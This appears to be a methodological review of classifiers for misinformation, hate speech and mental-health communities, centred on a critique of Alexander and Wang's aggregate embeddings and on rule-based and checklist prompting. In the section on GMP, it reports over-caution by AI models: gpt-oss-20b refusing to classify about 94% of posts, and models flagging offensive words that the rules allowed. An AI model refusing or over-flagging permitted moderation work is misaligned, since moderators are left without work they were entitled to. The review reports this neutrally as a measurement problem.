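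News events bring claims that no detector has seen. In *Lifelong Evolution* (2025), a method for detecting fake news about emerging events was 82% to 87% accurate on five events from Pheme. The test was not zero-shot, because the method updates itself with recent knowledge and labelled examples. *Misinformation Span Detection in Videos via Audio Transcripts* (2026) trained models on earlier months and tested them on later ones. Macro-F1 fell in the second half of 2022, even for models trained on every previous month. When the models were tested on another dataset, the best macro-F1 was 0.72. The later-period score on ISOT, by contrast, was almost perfect, which suggests that testing on a later period is only demanding when the claims or publishers change.

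*Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) extracts a "falsehood direction", a pattern in a language model's internal activations that separates false claims from true ones. A direction extracted from AVeriTeC, a dataset whose claims depend on retrieved documents, lost up to 20% of its accuracy on the FACTORS dataset. On LIAR, its accuracy barely fell with some models and rose slightly with others. Larger models generally lost less accuracy.

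Misinformation detectors can agree well with human labels and still flag different posts. In *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), a study of cancer misinformation on Reddit, language models scored a weighted F1 of 0.85 to 0.89 on 390 posts that people had labelled. When two models classified a much larger collection, they flagged 4,883 posts between them, but both flagged only 35% of these. A moderator who replaced one model with the other would get a very different list of posts.

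### Giving the model evidence

A large language model has some facts from its training that it can use without a search engine. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, tested how well these facts help models recognise fake news, using 6,798 fake articles written by language models. Some articles expanded a false statement into a story. Others started from true facts and made small changes, or placed a true claim in a false context. For the articles that the researchers had refined over one or more rounds, the table gives the share that each model recognised as fake.

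| How the article was made | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, medium thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free invention on a topic | 10.4% | 67.4% | 91.5% |
| False statement expanded | 29.2% | 87.6% | 94.7% |
| Small changes to true facts | 1.6% | 51.7% | 66.0% |
| True claim in a false context | 1.8% | 47.3% | 65.8% |
| Invented context for a claim | 1.6% | 56.5% | 78.1% |
| Imitation of a real article | 12.4% | 63.7% | 74.9% |

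The two newer models detected far more of the fake articles than GPT-4o did, and every model detected wholly invented stories more often than stories that slightly altered true facts. All the articles are fake, so the table shows only recall, and the false alarm rate on real news is unknown.

Search lets a model check facts that it never learned or that have changed. *Look It Up* (2025) found that web search substantially improved the factual accuracy of commercial language models at low cost. One precise search was a good choice for questions with stable answers. When the information was changing quickly, further searches helped less and less, which is a problem for moderators because rumours often spread before anyone has reliable facts. The study used general questions rather than posts from online communities, so it doesn't show how much search would help a moderator.

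Models can also misuse good evidence. When *LiveFact* (2026) gave leading models enough evidence to call a claim fake, they often answered "ambiguous" or refused to answer. *MisSpans* (Liu, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 language models a true news story alongside an altered version and asked them to mark the false passages. Every model scored an F1 below 0.5. This task is harder than giving a true-or-false verdict, and the two expert annotators' exact choices matched with an F1 of only about 0.70 on a sample of 30 stories.

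Researchers can measure what retrieval adds by running the same model on the same claims with and without evidence. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses four evidence conditions, one of which imitates search results. It also varies whether the model sees the claim alone, the claim with the date the evidence was collected, or the full question and answer that contained the claim. Dates matter because a search made months later may find an article debunking the exact claim, and the resulting score would overstate how well the detector handles a rumour on the day it appears.

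### Using a hate detector to find misinformation

A moderator could use a hate detector to find misinformation communities if those communities were also unusually hateful. Cinelli, Pelicon and colleagues examined this link in *Dynamics of online hate and misinformation* (2021), using about 1.3 million comments on Italian YouTube videos about COVID-19. They used a list from Italy's communications regulator to mark 17 channels as "questionable", meaning likely to spread misinformation, and treated the other 7,140 as reliable.

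An Italian version of BERT was fine-tuned on about 60,000 comments that annotators had labelled acceptable, inappropriate, offensive or violent. On a separate random sample of about 10,500 comments, it agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. It was weakest on violent comments, with an F1 of 0.39, compared with 0.55 between annotators.

Questionable channels received 8% of all comments and 9% of the offensive and violent ones. If a moderator flagged every offensive or violent comment to find discussions on questionable channels, about 9% of the flags would be correct, barely better than flagging comments at random.

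Among users, the difference was in the opposite direction: about 23% of comments from people who commented mostly on reliable channels were unacceptable, compared with about 17% from people who commented mostly on questionable ones. Both groups were more likely to be abusive on the other side's channels. On a channel that spreads misinformation, a hate detector could therefore flag people who are arguing against the false claims.

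Cinelli and colleagues found no evidence of a strict relationship between toxic language and involvement in the misinformation community on YouTube. Their misinformation labels describe channels, though, and a comment under a questionable video may be accurate. YouTube may also have removed some of the worst comments before the researchers collected them. A direct test would need posts that annotators had judged separately for hate and falsity.

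## Classifying single posts or groups of posts

Cinelli and colleagues labelled whole channels, and a moderator may also want to classify a whole forum or everything one member has written. Classifiers are usually far more accurate on groups of posts than on single posts, so a score for groups is a poor guide to accuracy on single posts and an even poorer guide to the people who wrote them.

### One classifier, two kinds of vector

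Alexander and Wang classified Reddit posts both singly and in groups. Their 54 subreddits include 34 support communities for psychiatric conditions, such as r/ADHD and r/SuicideWatch, and six control communities. They used the other 14, which they classed as hate speech or misinformation, only in later tests. They collected 1,000 posts from each subreddit, working backwards from September 15, 2022, and kept the title and body of every post.

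Alexander and Wang turned this text into two kinds of vector with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 model. A single-post vector represents one post, and they made 50 of these for each of 24 subreddits. An aggregate vector, which they call a distilled embedding, represents many posts from one subreddit joined into a long text. Each subreddit's posts exceeded the model's length limit, so they split the posts into several texts. r/ADHD needed 31 texts of about 32 posts each, and r/ShowerThoughts needed only four. They write that the support communities' 866 aggregates contain over 800,000 posts, but 34 subreddits with 1,000 posts each make 34,000 posts, or about 39 per aggregate.

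Their logistic regression had 18 classes, 17 for the conditions and one for the control communities.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Accuracy of always giving the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 single posts | 921 aggregates | 86% | 0.86 | 12% |
| 921 aggregates | 1,200 single posts | 45% | 0.41 | 25% |

In the second test, the classifier labelled roughly 490 of the 1,200 posts as substance use, the class with the most training aggregates, and 49 of those labels were correct. Alexander and Wang concluded that single posts are better for training and aggregates are better for testing, and used that combination for the rest of the study.

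### Why groups are easier to classify

Averaging can produce a difference like this even if neither kind of training is better. Suppose a classifier gives each post a score. Scores average +0.5 for class A and −0.5 for class B, and each class's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The best rule is to answer "A" for any score above zero, but it is right for only 60% of single posts because the two curves overlap heavily.

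The average of n posts from class A still centres on +0.5, but its standard deviation shrinks to 2/√n, because unusually high and low posts partly cancel out. The accuracy of the same rule is then

accuracy = Φ(0.5 / (2/√n)) = Φ(√n / 4)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre.

| Posts averaged | Standard deviation | Accuracy | Accuracy if communities also differ |
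|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 60% | 60% |
| 16 | 0.50 | 84% | 76% |
| 64 | 0.25 | 98% | 81% |
| No limit | 0 | 100% | 84% |

Every row uses the same rule, "above zero", so the rise in accuracy from 60% to 98% comes from averaging more posts. A classifier trained on averages of 64 posts would learn the same rule and still classify only 60% of single posts correctly.

The last column represents a move between subreddits more closely. Averaging removes only what varies from post to post, so it leaves in the jargon and favourite topics that all the posts in a subreddit share. The column assumes that each community's average differs from the class average by its own amount, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Accuracy on a new community then levels off at 84% as the researcher averages more of its posts.

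To compare training units, researchers have to keep the test unit the same, which takes four scores, one for each combination of training and test unit. Alexander and Wang published two, but these differ in training unit, test unit and mix of classes, so they don't show which training unit is better. They describe the other two combinations only in words. Classifiers trained on single posts did much better on aggregates than on single posts, as the averaging argument predicts. Aggregates were also "superior" to single posts for classifying vectors of their own kind. If this means that training on aggregates beat 86% when the test set was also aggregates, then single posts were worse training data for recognising aggregates. Such a score would need whole subreddits held out from training.

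Alexander and Wang suggest that joining posts also cancels out some speech patterns that a classifier needs for single posts. They may be right, but checking this would require the score of a classifier both trained and tested on single posts. If that score were also near 45%, the difficulty of single posts would explain the whole result, but if it were 70%, training on aggregates would have made the classifier much worse at classifying single posts.

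The right test unit depends on the decision a moderator is making. A tool that removes individual posts needs a test on single posts, because a score of 86% on groups of posts would be weak evidence of how often it removes the wrong one.

### Joining posts before embedding them

The averaging argument strictly applies to embedding each post separately and then averaging the vectors. Alexander and Wang joined the posts first and embedded the combined text, which is only roughly equivalent.

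Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, tested how closely a weighted sum of sentence embeddings matches the embedding of the whole document. They used documents from five collections, one of them made up of Reddit posts. Across eight models, the best weights accounted for 87.6% of the variance on average, with a range from 75% to 99%. They fitted the weights to each document separately, so a plain average would match less well. Earlier sentences tended to get larger weights even after Lee and colleagues shuffled the sentences, so this doesn't only reflect writers putting their main point first.

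In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) tested texts that are closer to an aggregate of unrelated posts. They joined three to six Wikipedia articles into texts of up to 8,192 tokens, varied the order, and compared the embedding of the whole text with the embedding of each article alone. Whichever article came first was the best represented, and the second and third were usually the worst. The bias was smaller in English than in German, Italian, Korean or Hindi.

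Neither study tested ada-002, but a later OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-large, has the same bias. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports that, for this model, the beginning of a passage has an average similarity of 0.87 to the full passage, compared with 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end.

An aggregate of 40 posts may therefore carry much less information than a plain average of 40 posts would. If the first post had ten times the weight of each of the others, the aggregate would be as noisy as a plain average of about 17 posts. In the example above, accuracy would fall from 94% to 85%. Embedding each post separately and averaging the vectors avoids this uneven weighting and uses about the same number of tokens.

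### Subreddits the classifier had not trained on

Alexander and Wang acknowledge that each subreddit's 50 single posts are also among the 1,000 posts in its aggregates. They argue that this overlap cannot explain their results, because the classifier trained on aggregates did worse even though its training data included all of its test posts. But one post is a small part of an aggregate, so a classifier learns little about it from the aggregate's vector.

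In the other direction, training posts make up 5% of a subreddit's test text, but they may not be spread evenly across the aggregates. The 50 training posts are the most recent ones, so if Alexander and Wang joined posts in date order, they would make up most of one or two aggregates and be absent from the rest.

A larger problem is that the classifier could recognise a familiar subreddit by its jargon. The 16 support subreddits that supplied no single posts for training avoid this problem, and they account for 402 of the 921 test aggregates. Alexander and Wang give no separate score for them, but the recall for each class limits what it could be. The lower limit assumes that as many of the class's errors as possible were in the new subreddits, and the upper limit assumes as few as possible.

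| Class | New subreddits | Aggregates from them | Recall, whole class | Possible recall on new subreddits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | r/adhdwomen | 28 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Borderline personality disorder | r/BorderlinePDisorder | 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eating disorders | r/AnorexiaNervosa, r/BingeEatingDisorder | 43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Anxiety disorders | r/Agoraphobia, r/Anxietyhelp | 45 | 0.97 | 0.96–1.00 |
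| Narcissistic personality disorder | r/NPD | 25 | 0.96 | 0.92–1.00 |
| Suicidality | r/Suicidal_Thoughts | 21 | 0.96 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Autism | r/aspergers | 28 | 0.82 | 0.68–1.00 |
| Substance use | r/addiction, r/alcoholicsanonymous, r/cripplingalcoholism | 85 | 0.73 | 0.65–0.95 |
| Bipolar disorder | r/bipolar2, r/BipolarReddit | 44 | 0.62 | 0.43–0.91 |
| Depression | r/depressed, r/depressionregimen | 58 | 0.61 | 0.41–0.91 |

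Together, these limits put accuracy on subreddits the classifier had not trained on between 74% and 97%. With 18 classes, even 74% is strong evidence that the classifier transferred. However, the 402 aggregates come from 16 subreddits, and those from the same subreddit tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less evidence than 402 independent aggregates would.

The classifier may have transferred by recognising the topic, since it learned about eating disorders only from r/bulimia and members of r/AnorexiaNervosa also discuss food and weight. The test cannot show whether it would recognise someone with an eating disorder who was writing about football. Some people probably post in both subreddits, and Alexander and Wang did not separate authors between the training and test data.

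About 63 of the 132 errors were aggregates that the classifier wrongly labelled as schizophrenia, a class with twice as many training posts as any other condition. Alexander and Wang say the reverse, that schizophrenia aggregates were misclassified as bipolar or schizotypal, but their own results give schizophrenia a recall of 1.00. They also suggest that many errors are nearly correct because the confused conditions often occur in the same person. That is reasonable for depression and anxiety, but so many psychiatric conditions occur together that one could excuse most confusions this way.

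### Grouping posts by author

Other researchers group posts by author, which also raises scores. *Exploring Gender Differences in Chronic Pain Discussions on Reddit* (2025) trained a neural network to predict a Reddit user's gender. The network reached an F1 of 0.67 from single posts and 0.86 from all of a user's posts.

The gain was smaller in *MindSET*, where Mankarious, Zirikly and colleagues (2025) tried to identify Reddit users who had written that they had a diagnosis. They removed posts about mental health so that the classifier could not simply rely on the name of the condition. Across five conditions, F1 was 78 to 82 for single posts and 83 to 86 for users. The two versions started from different language models, which makes the comparison less clear.

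The user version may also have received very little of each user's text. Mankarious and colleagues list a maximum input of 256 tokens, enough for two or three posts, but users with a diagnosis had written more than 230 posts on average. A simpler classifier that counted the words in all of a user's posts scored between 85 and 89.

A researcher can vary the number of posts to find out how many a classifier needs. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) averages the features of each user's first k posts and trains a logistic regression on the averages. Users with fewer than k posts drop out, so scores for larger k come only from users who post more. Scoring the same users at every k would avoid this.

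Averaging works well when the evidence is spread over most of a person's posts, as evidence of gender may be, but hate is often concentrated in a few posts. If ten of a user's 200 tweets are hateful, the other 190 make up 95% of the average. *Like Sheep Among Wolves* (2018), an early study of hateful Twitter users, warns that analyzing users rather than single posts may make it harder to find people who spread hate only occasionally.

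*Profiling Hate Speech Spreaders on Twitter Task at PAN 2021* (Rangel, De La Peña Sarracén and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition to identify hate spreaders from groups of their tweets. The organisers labelled a user as a hate spreader if annotators had found more than ten hateful tweets, and gave the competitors each user's last 200 tweets. Half the users were hate spreaders. Of the 66 teams, the best reached an accuracy of 75% in English and 85% in Spanish, on only 100 test users per language. Together, the entries wrongly flagged 39% of the English users who were not labelled as hate spreaders and 28% of the Spanish ones. Rangel and colleagues warn that such errors can have ethical and legal consequences.

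Counting flagged posts avoids the dilution but penalises people who post a lot. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts, and a moderator reviews anyone with at least two flags. A member with 20 harmless posts has a 6% chance of review, and a member with 200 has a 91% chance. Raising the score needed to flag a post helps. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026), an experiment in Nigeria, selected users with at least two posts, reposts or likes that a classifier had scored above 0.9 for hate and judged to be aimed at an ethnic group. When the researchers read the activity of 50 of these users, about 80% had clearly engaged in ethnic hate.

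For misinformation, the count also has to account for the user's stance on the claim. *SMSD* (2026), a method for finding the users who spread a given false post, points out that someone who shares the post to debunk it would normally get the same label as someone who believes it. The method therefore predicts whether each of a user's tweets about the claim supports, denies, questions or is neutral towards it, and combines these predictions before labelling the user.

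A detector can also use a group of posts to judge a single one. The method in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (2026) joins an author's texts in chronological order. To label the author, it averages the embeddings of all the tokens. To label one text, it processes the whole series but bases the prediction on the last token of that text. A moderator would still get a verdict on each post, and the detector could take into account how its author usually writes.

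### From a group to a person

Drawing conclusions about individuals from group data can lead to the ecological fallacy. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) traces the warning about this error to Robinson in 1950 and uses elections as an example. A district's vote totals do not show how its White, Black and Hispanic voters each voted, because every district contains a mixture of these groups.

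A forum's members also differ from one another. A tenth of them might write all of its hateful posts, so a classifier could correctly call the forum hateful even though most members had written nothing hateful. Even without such differences, a rule can be much less accurate on single posts than on groups. The rule in the averaging example classifies 98% of groups of 64 posts correctly but misclassifies 40% of single posts.

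An aggregate usually contains little from any one person. In the groups of hate subreddits that *The Peripatetic Hater* examined, users averaged between 1.5 and 2.8 comments each. Alexander and Wang wanted their aggregates to dilute individual habits of speech, and selected posts only by age, with no limit per author. A typical aggregate may therefore contain posts from forty people, or from a few busy members and some visitors.

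The labels can also be wrong, because people who join a support forum may be worried relatives or may suspect a condition that they do not have. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, trained classifiers on three kinds of online behaviour that researchers had used in place of a diagnosis. According to a summary in *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025), the classifiers did well on data labelled in the same way but poorly on patients whom clinicians had diagnosed.

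Alexander and Wang say the lack of confirmed diagnoses is their study's greatest limitation, and add that clinicians diagnose individuals, not groups. They still argue that the subreddits are effective proxies for the conditions, partly because the classifier identified the subreddits so accurately. But both the training and test labels came from the subreddits. The 86% accuracy shows that the subreddits differ in what people write there, and it would be just as high if half the members had no condition.

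Some of the signals that classifiers recognise in a forum also appear in what people post elsewhere. *MATCHA* (2026), a Chinese dataset, compares posts in communities devoted to a disorder with posts on users' own homepages. Classifiers reached a macro-F1 of 0.953 on the community posts and 0.842 on the homepage posts, where explicit mentions of a disorder or its treatment were about a quarter as common. The classifiers predict whether a user belongs to the group that the researchers collected for a disorder, and *MATCHA* states that this does not predict a clinical diagnosis.

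## Testing on categories the classifier was never taught

When a closed-set classifier labels text from a category it wasn't trained on, its output can show which known class the text most resembles, but not whether the resemblance is close. This limits what Alexander and Wang could learn from their last two tests, in which they used a classifier trained on 17 psychiatric conditions and a control group to label text from hate speech and misinformation communities.

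### Why an unfamiliar text can get a confident label

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and a logistic regression has to separate posts about sport from posts about cookery. The sport posts follow a bell curve centred at (−1, 0) and the cookery posts one centred at (1, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The second number doesn't help tell the two apart, so its weight is zero and the classifier computes z = 2x₁. A typical recipe at (1, 0) gets a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88 for cookery.

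Now suppose a love letter has the embedding (3, 4). It is 4.5 units from the centre of the cookery posts, farther than almost any recipe, and 5.7 from the centre of the sport posts. The classifier uses only the first coordinate, so it computes z = 6 and gives cookery a probability of 0.998, which is higher than a typical recipe gets.

Logistic regression measures how far a text lies beyond the boundary between classes, which is slightly different from picking the nearest known class, as researchers often say closed-set classifiers do. A text can be far beyond the boundary and also far from every training text, so a high probability doesn't mean that the training data included anything similar.

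### Hate speech communities sorted into psychiatric conditions

Alexander and Wang trained the classifier on single posts and tested it on aggregate vectors, the combination that had scored 86% on communities with known labels. There were 218 vectors from nine hate speech subreddits and 65 from five misinformation subreddits.

| Label the classifier gave | Hate speech vectors | Misinformation vectors |
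|---|---|---|
| Narcissistic personality disorder | 85 | 1 |
| Schizoid personality disorder | 53 | 0 |
| Control | 44 | 48 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 15 | 0 |
| Antisocial personality disorder | 8 | 0 |
| Complex post-traumatic stress disorder | 5 | 0 |
| Anxiety disorders | 1 | 9 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0 | 3 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0 | 3 |
| Schizophrenia | 0 | 1 |
| Five other conditions | 7 | 0 |
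| Total | 218 | 65 |

The classifier put 79.8% of the hate speech vectors in a disorder class, compared with 26.2% of the misinformation vectors. It assigned half of the hate speech vectors to the narcissistic, borderline and antisocial disorders, which psychiatrists group as Cluster B. Alexander and Wang see this as consistent with earlier studies that linked hate speech to narcissism and psychopathy.

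The 79.8% is close to what random labelling would produce. Disorder communities supplied 900 of the 1,200 training posts, so a classifier that assigned labels at random, in proportion to its training data, would put 75% of the vectors in a disorder class. The pattern within the disorder classes is harder to explain by chance. The narcissistic and schizoid classes each had 50 training posts, about 4% of the total, so random labelling would put about nine vectors in each, but the classifier put 85 in the narcissistic class and 53 in the schizoid class.

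In its first test, the classifier correctly classified all 55 control vectors, so it didn't label everything as a disorder. But all six control subreddits had supplied training posts. Alexander and Wang never tested an ordinary community that was new to the classifier, so nobody knows what share of vectors from, say, a relationship advice or political forum it would assign to a disorder class. If that share were also 80%, the hate speech result would mean little. The misinformation result is somewhat reassuring, since those subreddits were also new and the classifier assigned most of their vectors to control.

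r/TheRedPill supplied 124 of the 218 hate speech vectors, so the totals in the table mostly describe one community. Alexander and Wang collected 1,000 posts from every subreddit, but posts on r/TheRedPill were so long that about eight filled one vector, compared with about 250 on r/CringeAnarchy. The share of vectors assigned to a disorder class in the other eight subreddits could be anywhere from 53% (50 of 94), if every r/TheRedPill vector went to a disorder class, to 100%, if all 44 control labels went to r/TheRedPill. Nearly all of the 85 narcissistic vectors could be from r/TheRedPill, or none. Calculating the shares for each subreddit and averaging the nine results would remove this problem.

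### Topic as a rival explanation

Six of the nine hate speech subreddits are mainly about men, women and the relations between them: r/TheRedPill, r/TruFemcels, r/MensRights, r/MGTOW, r/Incels and r/Gender_Critical. They supplied 199 of the 218 vectors. r/Chodi, which Reddit banned for hate speech, and r/CringeAnarchy supplied four each. The test is therefore much better evidence about hostility between the sexes than about hate speech in general, and subject matter may explain many of the matches. MGTOW stands for "men going their own way", which includes living without women. People in a schizoid support group may also often write about living without a partner, and a classifier could match the two communities on that alone.

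Alexander and Wang accept this kind of explanation for misinformation. They suggest that the pandemic, a topic that makes people anxious, partly explains why nine vectors were assigned to anxiety disorders, since three of the five misinformation subreddits were about COVID-19 or its vaccines. They don't apply the same reasoning to relationships and the hate speech vectors.

Alexander and Wang checked whether the result depended on particular classes. When they removed the narcissistic and schizoid classes from training, some of the vectors previously assigned to them moved to the control class, and many moved to the complex post-traumatic stress disorder, borderline and antisocial classes. When they also removed the complex post-traumatic stress disorder class, its vectors moved to the borderline and antisocial classes. None went to ordinary post-traumatic stress disorder. They take this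 as evidence that five disorders, rather than two, are linked to hate speech.

The reruns show that the order of resemblance is not arbitrary. But a closed-set classifier has to assign the displaced vectors to one of its remaining classes, so the second-best match is not a separate finding. Adding classes would be more informative than removing them. If Alexander and Wang had added dating advice, divorce and political argument to the training data and the classifier had assigned the vectors to those classes, topic would explain the match better than any disorder. If the vectors had kept their original assignments, the psychiatric reading would be much stronger.

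Some classifiers also have a "sink", a class that collects inputs that fit no other class. Alexander and Wang discuss a related problem in fake image detectors and argue that it mainly affects classifiers with two classes. Their second test is a counterexample, because it had 18 classes and substance use acted as a sink. In the classifier they used on hate speech, the sink was schizophrenia, but the classifier assigned no hate speech vectors to that class, so a sink doesn't explain the narcissistic and schizoid matches.

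### What the support communities stand for

Even if the match is not due to topic, it links hate speech communities to support communities, not to patients. Alexander and Wang had no confirmed diagnoses, but they trust the support communities as stand-ins for the conditions, partly because of the classifier's accuracy.

They also mapped the aggregate vectors with a method called Mapper. It reduces each vector to two numbers, divides the resulting plane into overlapping tiles, groups nearby vectors within each tile, and links groups that share a vector. All 866 vectors from the support communities were in one linked region. The hate speech vectors joined that region near the narcissistic and schizoid communities, while nearly all the control vectors were separate from it.

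The map uses the same embeddings as the classifier, so similarities in topic would appear in both. The separation of the control vectors is also unsurprising, because r/apple, r/Agriculture and r/askscience have little in common with each other or with mental health. The 34 communities that discuss mental health would probably form one region even if many of their members had misdiagnosed themselves.

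Alexander and Wang are least confident about the result for the schizoid community, which received 53 vectors. Schizoid personality disorder involves emotional detachment, which they find hard to reconcile with hate speech. They suspect some members have antisocial personality disorder instead and have mistaken a lack of empathy for a lack of interest in other people. They say settling the question will probably require text from people with a confirmed diagnosis.

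They also state that their results do not show that people with psychiatric disorders are inclined to hate speech, and that the direction of any influence is unknown. Members of hateful communities might pick up a way of writing that resembles a disorder. The researchers still propose that campaigns against hate speech could borrow from the therapies for the matching disorders. That proposal needs evidence about individuals, which a comparison of forums can't provide.

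### Letting the classifier reject a text

A reject option lets a classifier leave a text unlabelled when it fits none of the classes. The simplest version sets a minimum probability, such as 0.7, and labels a text only if a class reaches it. Another version sets a maximum distance from the centre of the nearest class. In the example with sport and cookery, 95% of the posts in each class lie within 2.45 units of its centre, so 2.45 is a reasonable limit.

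| Text | Embedding | Highest probability | Distance to nearest centre | Minimum probability of 0.7 | Maximum distance of 2.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical recipe | (1, 0) | 0.88 | 0 | Labels it | Labels it |
| Diet for runners | (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 1.1 | Rejects it | Labels it |
| Tax form | (0, 4) | 0.50 | 4.1 | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| Love letter | (3, 4) | 0.998 | 4.5 | Labels it | Rejects it |

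The probability rule rejects texts that lie between two known classes, such as the diet for runners, but misses the love letter. The distance rule finds texts unlike anything in training, such as the love letter, but accepts the diet, even though the classifier can't tell whether it is about sport or cookery. A developer can use both rules. In real embeddings, some directions vary much more than others, so researchers often divide by the spread in each direction before they measure the distance.

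Developers can set the distance limit without any examples of the unseen category. They set aside some posts from the known classes, measure how far each one is from the centre of its class, and choose the limit that accepts 95% of them. To simulate a new category, they can leave one known class out of training and then give its posts to the finished classifier. The main results are the share of left-out posts that the classifier rejects and the share of familiar posts that it wrongly rejects.

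Alexander and Wang could have run this test 17 times, leaving out a different condition each time. The results would probably vary a lot. A classifier that has never seen posts about eating disorders might reject them easily, while posts about complex post-traumatic stress disorder would closely resemble those in the ordinary post-traumatic stress class. An average over all 17 would hide this difference, so each left-out class needs its own score.

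The limit also has to be set on the same kind of vector that is being tested. Single posts scatter more widely around their class centre than aggregates do, because aggregation partly cancels out the differences between posts. A limit set on single posts would therefore be far too loose for aggregates and might accept nearly all of them. A limit set on aggregates from communities outside the training data could have divided the 218 hate speech vectors into those close to a disorder class, those close to control and those close to neither. Readers can't tell the first group from the third using the published numbers.

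### Describing the category in words

A moderator who already knows what the new category is can describe it. One method embeds the description with the same model that embeds the posts, then compares each post with it. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for a post *a* and a description *d* is

similarity = (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ) / (length of a × length of d)

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The classifier either picks the description with the highest similarity or flags every post whose similarity is above a threshold.

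The method takes little effort, but a description is a different kind of text from the posts it describes. "Posts that attack people because of their religion" reads more like a newspaper report about religious hatred than like an insult, so the report could easily get the higher similarity score. Embedding a few made-up example posts instead would reduce this problem. The moderator would still need some labelled posts to choose a threshold, because a similarity score is not a probability.

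Giving a language model the written rules avoids comparing vectors. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested how well models follow rules that change from place to place. They wrote four sets of rules, for comments on a news livestream, an esports chat, shopping reviews and a coding forum, and applied each set to the same 2,000 posts. Each set lists what is forbidden and permits everything else. A general insult breaks the rules of the shopping site but not those of the esports chat, which forbids insults only when they are about gender.

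The table shows the average F1 over the four sets of rules, first with the rules alone and then with two worked examples added.

| Model | Rules only | Rules and two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.54 | 0.56 |

These models are all well behind the current ones, but the scores are low even for models of their time. Dong and colleagues blame safety training, which they think leads models to flag offensive words that the rules allow. As evidence, they cite GPT-4.1, whose precision was 0.72 on the shopping rules and 0.51 on the esports rules.

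A lower share of violations could produce the same drop. Based on the published counts of violation types, at most about a quarter of the posts break the esports rules, while at least 30% break the shopping rules. If the share of violations fell from 45% to 25%, a model's score would fall from 0.72 to 0.51 even if its recall and false alarm rate stayed the same. Dong and colleagues would need to compare false alarm rates to show that safety training caused the drop.

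The labels may also be unreliable. Three language models labelled the posts, and a person decided only when all three disagreed, which happened for 30% of the posts. Two of those models, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, scored only about 0.6 when tested against the labels they had helped to produce. Dong and colleagues did not measure how well people agree when applying these rules, so we don't know what score would count as good.

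Letting models reason at length before answering raised DeepSeek's average from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55. Dong and colleagues recommend turning the reasoning off, mainly because it worsened results on a separate task, listing every violation in a post.

Some models refuse to classify posts. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b gave no usable answer to about 94% of the posts under three of the four sets of rules, and Dong and colleagues left it out of their results. A moderator still has to judge the posts that a tool refuses to classify, so a test should count refusals as errors or report them separately.

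### Breaking the category into questions

The checklist that Girón and colleagues use for hate speech is a more controlled form of prompting. The language model answers each of the ten questions in a separate request, so its answer to one can't affect the others. The questions cover the target, hostility, slurs, dehumanising language, scapegoating, calls for exclusion, threats and incitement. The last two are whether the writer endorses the hateful message or is only quoting it, and whether members of the group would reasonably feel attacked. If the model refuses to answer, the program takes whichever of "Yes" and "No" is more probable as the next word, so every post gets an answer.

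The table compares the ROC AUC of this method with that of asking the model directly whether a text is hate speech. ETHOS is a small set of social media comments, and Stormfront contains posts from a white supremacist forum.

| Test dataset | Llama 3.2, 1B: direct | Llama 3.2, 1B: checklist | Gemma 3, 4B: direct | Gemma 3, 4B: checklist | Mistral Small, 24B: direct | Mistral Small, 24B: checklist |
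|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHOS | 0.713 | 0.724 | 0.819 | 0.882 | 0.834 | 0.912 |
| HateCheck | 0.718 | 0.743 | 0.812 | 0.880 | 0.877 | 0.956 |
| HateXplain | 0.534 | 0.519 | 0.619 | 0.806 | 0.625 | 0.802 |
| MHS | 0.599 | 0.634 | 0.671 | 0.819 | 0.686 | 0.796 |
| Stormfront | 0.726 | 0.708 | 0.797 | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.921 |

The checklist helped the two larger models on every dataset, most of all on HateXplain. The model with 1 billion parameters gained little, probably because it answers the individual questions badly. The comparison is not quite fair to direct prompting, which had no explanations, worked examples or labelled posts to draw on. The checklist's prompts include explanations and worked examples, and its decision tree learned from labelled posts in other datasets. Adding explanations and examples to the direct prompt would show how much of the gain comes from splitting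 up the question.

Girón and colleagues also write that the checklist generalises consistently better than fine-tuning, but this depends on their measure, which divides the AUC on a new dataset by the AUC on the training dataset. A detector's score therefore rises if it does worse on the training dataset. With Llama 3.2 1B trained on MHS, the checklist scored 108% on this measure and fine-tuning 99%, although the average AUC on the other datasets was 0.684 for the checklist and 0.851 for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had the higher average AUC on new datasets in 16 of the 24 combinations of eight language models and three training sets. The checklist's largest advantage in average AUC was with Mistral trained on HateXplain, where it averaged 0.901 and fine-tuning 0.658.

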